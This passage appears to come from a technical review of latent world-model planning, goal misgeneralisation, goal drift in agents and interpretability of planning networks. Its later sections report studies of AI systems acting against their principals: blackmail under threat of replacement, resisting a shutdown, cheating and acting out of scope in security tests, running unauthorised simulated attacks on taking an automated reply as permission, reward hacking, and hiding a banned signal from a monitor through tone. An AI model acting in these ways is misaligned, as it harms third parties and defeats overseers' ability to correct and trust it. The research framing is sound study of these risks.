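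| Steps to the goal | One level | Two levels | Two levels, restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| 50 | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% |
| 75 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |

When Caselli and colleagues gave the lower planner subgoals from recorded successful runs, it succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time at 50 steps, so it was not the main problem. They then examined upper plans with two macro-actions. With the recorded macro-actions, the average squared error of the predicted state was 0.081 at the first waypoint and 0.216 at the second. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, it was 0.347 at the first and only 0.011 at the second. CEM had found plans that were predicted to pass through a bad intermediate state and still end almost exactly at the goal, but the lower planner receives only the intermediate state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a subgoal that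 the lower level can't carry out "a model-induced fiction".

When the upper level planned once at the start and kept its subgoals, success at 50 steps rose to 64.0 per cent, well above the single-level planner. The same approach reduced success at 75 steps to 22.0 per cent, because the agent could no longer correct a bad upper plan. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the hierarchy, because Caselli and colleagues report the best setting for each planner and tried more settings with two levels than with one.

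In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), a generative model proposes the subgoals, and the search can vary only the model's random noise input. This makes unrealistic subgoals less likely, but planning takes longer.

### Goals in the form of images

In all these trials, a person chose the objective and expressed it as an image of the finished scene. The upper planner found subgoals that nobody had specified, such as moving the gripper to the cup. These are instrumental goals in a narrow sense, since the search could only combine movements like those in the recordings, and the cost function measured only resemblance to the image. The arm had no way to acquire money or computers, no off switch to protect, and no competing goal to pursue.

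No single image describes a broad objective such as keeping a warehouse running. An agent with that objective would have to work out for itself, over months, which situations count as success. A 70 per cent success rate at moving cups is therefore no evidence about whether such an agent would seek power or keep to its assignment.

The trials don't test LeCun's claim about guardrails either, because neither E₁ nor E₂ includes a cost for harm. Damage would raise the cost only if it made the predicted final scene look less like the goal. In a comparison test, Octo, a trained policy that does no planning, was controlling the robot when it broke a drawer. The team scored each trial only by whether the task succeeded.

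### Whether a lower cost means progress

Even with a goal as simple as an image, a plan can have a low cost and a bad result. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call a planner's cost aligned with its task if it ranks every pair of plans in the same order as their real results. A cost based on the distance between latent states can fail this test even when the states contain all the relevant information, such as the block's position and angle, because that distance may depend mostly on something else.

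They measure alignment with *Spearman's rank correlation*. For n plans without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a plan's rank by predicted cost and its rank by real result. If the cost ranks four plans 1, 2, 3, 4 and their real ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Their main measure, *Plan-Real Spearman*, averages ρ over 30 pairs of start and goal, with 64 random plans for each. *CEM-stage Spearman* repeats the calculation at the beginning, middle and end of the search.

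The table compares versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T after the same short training. One addition to training trains the model so that a small extra network can infer which action led from one latent state to the next. The other does the same for the action that leads towards a goal. Wang and colleagues discard these networks before planning.

| Version | ρ, random plans | ρ, final elites | Success |
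|---|---|---|---|
| Without the term that keeps latent states spread out | 0.03 | −0.10 | 2.0% |
| Original | 0.28 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| With the first addition | 0.42 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| With both additions | 0.41 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

A simple statistical model could recover the block's state from the last three versions about equally well, so the amount of information doesn't explain their success rates. Rank correlation explains only part of the difference, because it rises with the first addition but not when success jumps from 64.0 to 92.7 per cent. Each version had only one training run. Most of the gap closes with longer training, after which Wang and colleagues report 96 per cent for the original and 98.7 per cent for their own version.

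Among the final elites, the correlation is close to zero for every version. Wang and colleagues derive a condition that helps to explain this. Suppose the latent distance between two states is always between m and M times the real distance, and the prediction error is at most ε. Then the cost is certain to rank a better plan above a worse one if

m · (real cost of the worse plan) > M · (real cost of the better plan) + 2ε.

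With m = 0.8, M = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, a plan that ends 1 unit from the goal is sure to have a lower cost than one that ends 2 units away, but might not have a lower cost than one that ends 1.5 units away. CEM narrows its search to plans with similar results, so the differences between them eventually become too small for the cost to rank them reliably. This does little harm if all the final plans are good, but if none is, the cost gives the search almost no guidance towards a better one nearby.

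### Scoring step H but executing K steps

A controller that replans before reaching the end of its plan can choose poor actions even when its cost ranks final states correctly. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) studied planners that score the state predicted for step H but execute only K steps before replanning.

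Suppose a block is three steps from its goal and the planner looks five steps ahead (H = 5). Pushing at once brings the block to the goal at step 3, and waiting two steps before pushing brings it there at step 5. Both plans end at distance 0, so they have the same cost. If the agent replans after every step (K = 1) and the search returns the waiting plan, the agent waits, replans from the same position and may wait again. With K = 5, either plan would have moved the block to the goal. The latent planner lacks the cost for each step away from the target that the stability proof in control theory uses to rule out this kind of delay.

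Vesessook and Yang tried two repairs. The first scores the state at step K instead of step H. In the example, the distance after one step is 2 for pushing and 3 for waiting, so the agent pushes. This repaired performance on Push-T and on a simple two-room navigation task. The second adds up the distances at every step, which gives 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 for pushing at once and 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9 for waiting. This largely repaired performance on a broader set of tasks.

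A result from Caselli and colleagues fits this explanation. At 50 steps, their single-level planner succeeded 36.0 per cent of the time when it executed one of five planned blocks of actions before replanning, and 52.7 per cent when it executed all five. Frequent replanning may also have reduced success for other reasons. Wang and colleagues executed every plan in full, so the mismatch does not affect their success rates.

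Neither repair helps an agent that must first move away from its goal. On a navigation task with a misleading direct route, the best planner with a single latent cost succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time. With waypoints and a local controller to reach them, the success rate rose to 78.8 to 92.7 per cent.

### When more search does not help

A planner can fail because its search missed a good plan or because its cost function gave a bad plan too low a cost. Jia and colleagues separate these cases by scoring an action sequence that is known to work. They call the case a search failure if this sequence has a lower cost than every recorded candidate, and a scoring failure if some candidate's cost is at least as low.

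Most Push-T failures were search failures, 29 of 34 with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures of the first model were scoring failures. The cost function itself was sound on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to images of what had actually happened, it gave a successful plan a better score than a failed one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent, close to chance, when they applied it to the world model's predictions.

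A planner that selects the candidate with the lowest predicted cost tends to select the largest underestimate. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and N candidates have nearly equal real costs, the selected candidate's real cost exceeds its predicted cost by about σ√(2 ln N). This gap is 4.3σ for 9,000 candidates and 4.6σ for 36,000. CEM's candidates are not independent, so Jia and colleagues tested the effect by quadrupling the size of the search.

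| Task set | Successes, normal search | Successes, four times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 96 tasks | 62 | 70 |
| Metaworld, 112 tasks | 45 | 43 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks but did not produce more successes. This supports part of Byrnes's argument about guardrails, that search can exploit errors in how a planner scores its plans. However, the errors here came from the world model's predictions, and successes did not reliably fall. With the other world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

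The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored the numbers in one Push-T model at lower precision and changed nothing else, scoring failures rose from 22 to 80 per cent of the model's failures. More computing time for planning would have been the wrong remedy for the lower-precision model.

For each of 168 further Metaworld tasks, the researchers retrieved 30 recorded movements with similar start and end positions. Using a world model to select among these movements solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging them without a world model solved 127. Averaging also brought the object to its goal more often, but it required many recordings and the hand's final position.

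## Controlled tests of whether agents keep to the objective they were given

An engineer can see the objective of a planner that works towards a goal image by looking at the image. When an agent learned from rewards or takes instructions in words, researchers have to infer its objective from its behaviour. A single observation is rarely enough, as with the coffee robot that went to an open door. In a controlled test, researchers change one thing, such as which door is open, and compare the agent's behaviour.

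### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, during training, but was at a random reachable spot in the test levels.

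The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

The researchers trained other agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it, and moving it in more levels helped further. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could only be hit by accident. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than that. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an advantage of 3.63 per cent for a standard agent in its own trial and suggests that this may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters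 and lava. The same paper reports that a method called ACE corrected the goal without any new information about rewards, but the ACE agent continued learning on the test levels, which Langosco's agents never saw in training.

Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the agent might have learned to go to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

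The *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just left of the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. A planner that used this critic as its terminal value would therefore stop at the wall, while the agent's own policy runs through it.

In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether shape or colour mattered, so an agent that chose by colour was pursuing the wrong goal only if the designer cared about shape.

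### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can also score badly in a new setting because its skills no longer work there. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, the path of an agent that went to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable if the agent was heading for a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the method put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 6.7 per cent. An agent that finds the correct goal also counts as goal-directed, so researchers have to check its reward as well. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

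Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training or a different prompt would get it to do so.

In one example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly, although its inputs included the reward it was receiving. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which does not count as goal misgeneralisation.

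The length of training episodes can also lead an agent to learn the wrong goal. In a grid with apples, monsters and shields, an agent earns rewards for apples and loses points when a monster hits it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so shields were useful. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agent's error came from a lack of experience with situations where shields were no longer useful, rather than from short-sightedness.

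A language model can show the same fault without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, each of which included a question about each unknown value before the answer. Given "6 + 2", the model output "What's 6?" before it answered 8.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

CoinRun agents have the wrong goal from the first test step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether a goal changes during a run by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the model's text, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each step was one quarter of trading. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other.

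In the comparison runs, the agent worked without interference. In the test runs, it received news of more successful competitors, emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and distracting technical questions. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the budget that went into the right stocks in the comparison run, minus the share in the test run. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

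Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it stated that the goal was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift for every model. With this prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may have come from agents interpreting an incomplete instruction, since a portfolio manager who hears that the fund's owners are unhappy might reasonably conclude that they want something else. The researchers also found that drift increased along with the models' tendency to repeat patterns as the text grew longer.

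A further version tested whether the agent kept pursuing a subgoal after it should have ended. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. The agent drifted more after longer temporary phases. The study measured buying the wrong stocks separately from failing to sell those left over from the temporary phase.

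### Newer models that inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal over 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from the assigned goal during 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The test resembles a real handover, in which one agent continues from another's record. A model that passes a test from a clean start may still go wrong when it takes over a task that another agent has mishandled.

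Their score at any moment is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent that inherits 60 in the wrong stocks and puts 40 of new money into the right ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 · (40 − 60)/100 = 0.6, although every new purchase was correct. In the longest handover test, where the temporary goal lasted 32 steps, most models recognised that the goal had changed and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps.

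Menon and colleagues tested whether unclear instructions were responsible by running the handover with and without a sentence saying that the budget included stocks the agent already held. When the sentence was added, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. The sentence made little or no difference for most other models.

In another test, the objective in the system prompt changed from profit to emissions after 15 steps, while the agent's own earlier messages stayed in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. An operator who tries to correct an agent by editing its instructions could therefore fail even if the agent doesn't resist, because its earlier messages influence it more than the new instruction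 does.

How often a model followed the system prompt in a direct conflict also did not predict how well it resisted drift. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models had drifted less than Qwen but mostly followed the user. The tests used ten runs per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

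A high drift score does not always mean worse conduct. In a second environment, set in an emergency room, the agent's assigned goal was to prioritise insured patients. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, and their deaths put pressure on the agent to depart from that goal. An agent that began to treat the sickest first would score as having drifted. The effect of taking over another agent's record varied considerably between the emergency room and the fund.

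### Blackmail under threat of replacement

An agent can keep its assigned goal and pursue it by harmful means. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Either condition alone led some models to act harmfully, and in one version Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

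*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, as survey material, a summary in which Anthropic reported that models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to act harmfully. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The scenario is contrived, since the threat, the secret and the means of using it all arrive within a few emails, and a model may treat them as cues for what happens next in a story. Lynch and colleagues partly tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. So believing it was in a test does not fully explain the model's behaviour. But the researchers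 did not assign these beliefs at random, and whatever led the model to call a run real may also have affected whether it attempted blackmail.

If the agent blackmails someone only when its replacement would pursue a different goal, its behavior fits the argument that agents protect their goals as a means of achieving them. If it acts harmfully even when the replacement would share its goal, that behavior needs another explanation. The model might have learned to value its own operation, or it might be imitating characters who value theirs. Counting blackmail attempts isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

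### Answering questions after a shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues (2025) had models work through a series of questions, fetching each with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that the next command to fetch a question would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. In the most extreme condition, one model sabotaged the shutdown 97 per cent of the time.

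*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the other models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also distinguishes three claims: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so unless people intervene, and, most strongly, that future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The question test bears mainly on the weakest claim, and some resistance may not be undesirable.

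The instructions in such a test can also conflict, because a model can't both answer all the questions and allow a shutdown halfway through. Stating that shutdown takes priority removes this ambiguity. Announcing the shutdown after the last question would also help show why a model resists. A model that resists only while questions remain may be trying to finish its work, like a coffee robot that blocks its off switch until it has delivered the cup. Unfinished work can't explain resistance after the last question.

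### Forbidden shortcuts in security tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security exercises in which they must find a hidden string while following rules about how to find it. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, including by acting outside the permitted scope. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

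| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 17 per cent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models. The agents that cheated were pursuing the assigned result by forbidden means, in tests that included no threat of replacement and no secret to exploit.

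### The September 2026 simulation

In September, AISI published a more elaborate test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a security exercise that was fully simulated, so no action could reach a live system. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. It recorded whether the model attacked simulated software outside the exercise, which nobody had asked it to do.

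GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. The unauthorised behaviour included deceiving simulated people.

A model's completion rate depends on its skill as well as its willingness to break the rules. If two models each begin an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one finishes 90 per cent of its attempts and the other 20 per cent, their completion rates are 27 and 6 per cent. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so greater skill at finishing attacks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

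Unclear instructions may have contributed. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs in its earlier tests with live internet access, but OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use that access. AISI also tried clearer instructions in the simulation. According to Help Net Security, these restricted the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified some of these actions as harmless or not forbidden.

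Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A request for permission is useful only if someone who can refuse reads it, and the automated reply was neither a refusal nor an approval. A further test could send a clear refusal and count how often the agent goes ahead anyway.

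Punto Informatico also mentions that a summary of earlier failed attempts preceded the unauthorised plan. If the testers supplied that summary, the 29.2 per cent figure describes an agent that already had reason to think the permitted routes would fail. The rate could be lower in a fresh task, but the condition is realistic because long-running agents often continue from a record of failures.

AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may recognize it is in a simulation. The model could then behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it believes nobody can be hurt. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such conduct outside a simulation.

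OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, because coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for an attack than a security exercise does, and a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of task. OpenAI also lists awareness of being tested as a limitation, and reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct.

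### Telling a wrong goal from a misunderstood task

The four meanings of an agent's "own objectives" help to sort these findings, although several have more than one possible explanation.

| Finding | Meaning it fits best | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run past the coin | wrong goal from training | accidental hits make the exact rate uncertain |
| Fund agents keep stocks from a temporary phase | stale subgoal | unclear rule about existing stocks |
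| Fund agents continue another agent's drift | goal drift | goal recognised but poorly carried out |
| Models attempt blackmail | assigned goal by harmful means | learned attachment to survival, or role-play |
| Models answer questions after a shutdown notice | assigned goal by harmful means | conflicting instructions |
| Astra attacks simulated outsiders | assigned goal by harmful means | unclear scope, or recognition of the simulation |

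CoinRun gives the clearest evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal. The researchers separated two goals that had coincided during training and checked that the agent's skills still worked. The test with a passable wall then ruled out one candidate for the goal the agent had learned. In the sphere test, the agent likewise shows its skill while following the wrong partner.

For language models, the simplest check is to state the rule more clearly and run the test again. If the behaviour stops, as it did for GPT-5-mini in the fund, a misunderstanding is the more likely explanation. But Menon and colleagues point out that an agent may read an ambiguous instruction in the way that best suits its existing preferences, and a clearer rule would then hide those preferences without removing them. If the behaviour continues, as Astra's occasionally did, the agent may have understood the rule and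 broken it, or failed to apply it at the right moment.

Researchers can also ask the agent to state its goal before it acts. Several of the fund agents identified the correct goal and still failed to follow it. They understood the task, but they may have failed because they were bad at selling old stocks, not because they were pursuing a rival goal. To test that, researchers could ask the same agent to sell a portfolio without showing it any earlier record. If it sells everything correctly, it has the necessary skill, and the old record probably caused the earlier failure.

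### MONA: training one step at a time

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to pursue its assigned reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which rewards can reinforce an action. The two training rules choose an action in state sᵢ as follows.

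```
ordinary:  maximise  r(s[i],a[i]) + expected sum of later rewards
MONA:      maximise  rI(s[i],a[i]) + rA(s[i],a[i])
```

In MONA, rI is the immediate reward and rA is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The rule resembles Bellman's equation with rA in place of the terminal value, except that rA is the overseer's forecast, made without seeing the outcome, whereas an ordinary terminal value comes from the rewards the agent later collects. The overseer therefore approves a plan only if its steps make sense to them.

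Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current step, for example by making a bad action look promising.

The simplest of the three test environments is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can put both in and earn the reward for each.

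Suppose the honest plan takes 5 steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes 15. Their total rewards are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. The result changes if the overseer scores each step by what the honest plan could still earn afterwards, which excludes the reward for the second box. After a step towards the hole, the honest plan has four steps left and can still earn 0.96. After a step towards the camera, it has six left and can still earn 0.94. Subtracting 0.01 for the step itself gives scores of 0.95 and 0.93, so the agent goes to the hole.

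In the experiment, the agent trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera, while agents trained over longer horizons did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer training horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon that was long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

In the other two environments, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the second on whether the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that let bad programs pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With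 MONA, measured reward was lower but the programs were better. This pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they think this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

In the other environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only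 the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

This change of label is strong evidence that nationality affected the decisions, but weaker evidence about why the model hid this effect. In one experiment, the model still conveyed the information through tone even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

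MONA also depends on how the overseer determines approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of a frozen copy of the model finishing the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on nationality through tone. The frozen copy responded to the tone, so the hidden signal improved the result and earned approval.

The method lowers performance because an agent trained this way will not learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why the plan is good. The researchers gave the example of move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

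The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The overseer has to keep steps small enough to judge, which gets harder as agents become able to do more damage in one step. Removing an incentive from training also doesn't remove a goal the model acquired in another way, such as from its earlier training on text. Both tests with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how well an overseer's approval would work over the hundreds of actions in a long task.

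## Evidence from inside neural networks of plans and goals

Researchers can only infer an agent's goal from behavioural tests, so they also look for plans and goals inside its neural network. The robot arm that works towards a goal image runs a search that engineers wrote, but a network trained only to earn rewards or predict text has no hand-written search. It might still represent future actions and use them to choose the next one, or it might only react to each situation with learned rules of thumb.

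*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimisation* for the strongest possibility, that a trained network is itself an optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well on the training objective. If the resulting network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. A mesa-objective that agrees with the training objective only on the training data would lead to goal misgeneralisation.

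The definition depends on how a system works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do it. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin might likewise have followed a fixed rule for moving right.

Evidence for mesa-optimisation has to support three claims, each harder to establish than the last:

- The network represents a plan.
- The plan guides the network's actions.
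- The network has a stable goal of its own.

### Reading a network and changing it

A running network produces lists of numbers, called its activity. A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as the direction of the next turn. A linear probe scores each possible answer k as w_k · g, where g is the activity and w_k is a list of weights, and picks the answer with the highest score.

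A probe may succeed by computing the answer itself. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. If these probes perform much worse, the trained network probably does most of the computation.

The network may also hold information that it doesn't use. Suppose the coffee robot's network computes two numbers. The first is +1 before a left turn and −1 before a right turn, and it controls the motors. The second records which side of the corridor a sign is on. If the signs in this building are always on the side where the robot turns, a probe that reads only the second number predicts every turn. But changing the second number doesn't affect the robot, whereas changing the first from +1 to −1 makes it turn right instead of left.

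An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information encoded in its activity. Researchers change the activity and observe whether the behaviour changes. A large change can disrupt any network, so they compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size. If the behaviour stays the same, that doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because a second copy may remain elsewhere in the network.

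### Routes in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied Sokoban-playing networks with a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns from rewards, without a built-in world model. It carries its activity over from one step to the next and has a separate set of numbers for each square of the board.

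In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how the player would next enter each square and which way a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the raw board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait before its first move.

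To test whether the network follows these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at each square on the short route, and the weights for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the results for the network's last layer.

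| Route changed | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely for the player's route, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so the comparison for boxes is more reliable. Each set of 200 levels also came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and mirrored. Even so, the effects are large and show that the represented plan guides the agent in simple levels.

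In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They report each probe's accuracy as an F1 score, which is 100 if the probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. They also measured how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended. In the last column, an intervention counts as a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

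| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but intervening with it seldom changed the agent's behaviour. Probing alone would not have revealed this. The box-direction probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance, and interventions with it changed about half of the actions. These interventions seemed to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, as an agent that replans at every step would.

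The player also sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points per step. The network's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Six forced pauses at the start of a level eliminated about 75 per cent of the early circles. The network had evidently learned to delay irreversible moves until its plan was better, an instrumental behaviour that nobody designed.

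### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular *channels*, each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a route in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. The image of the board activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
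2. Fixed connections extend these beginnings square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

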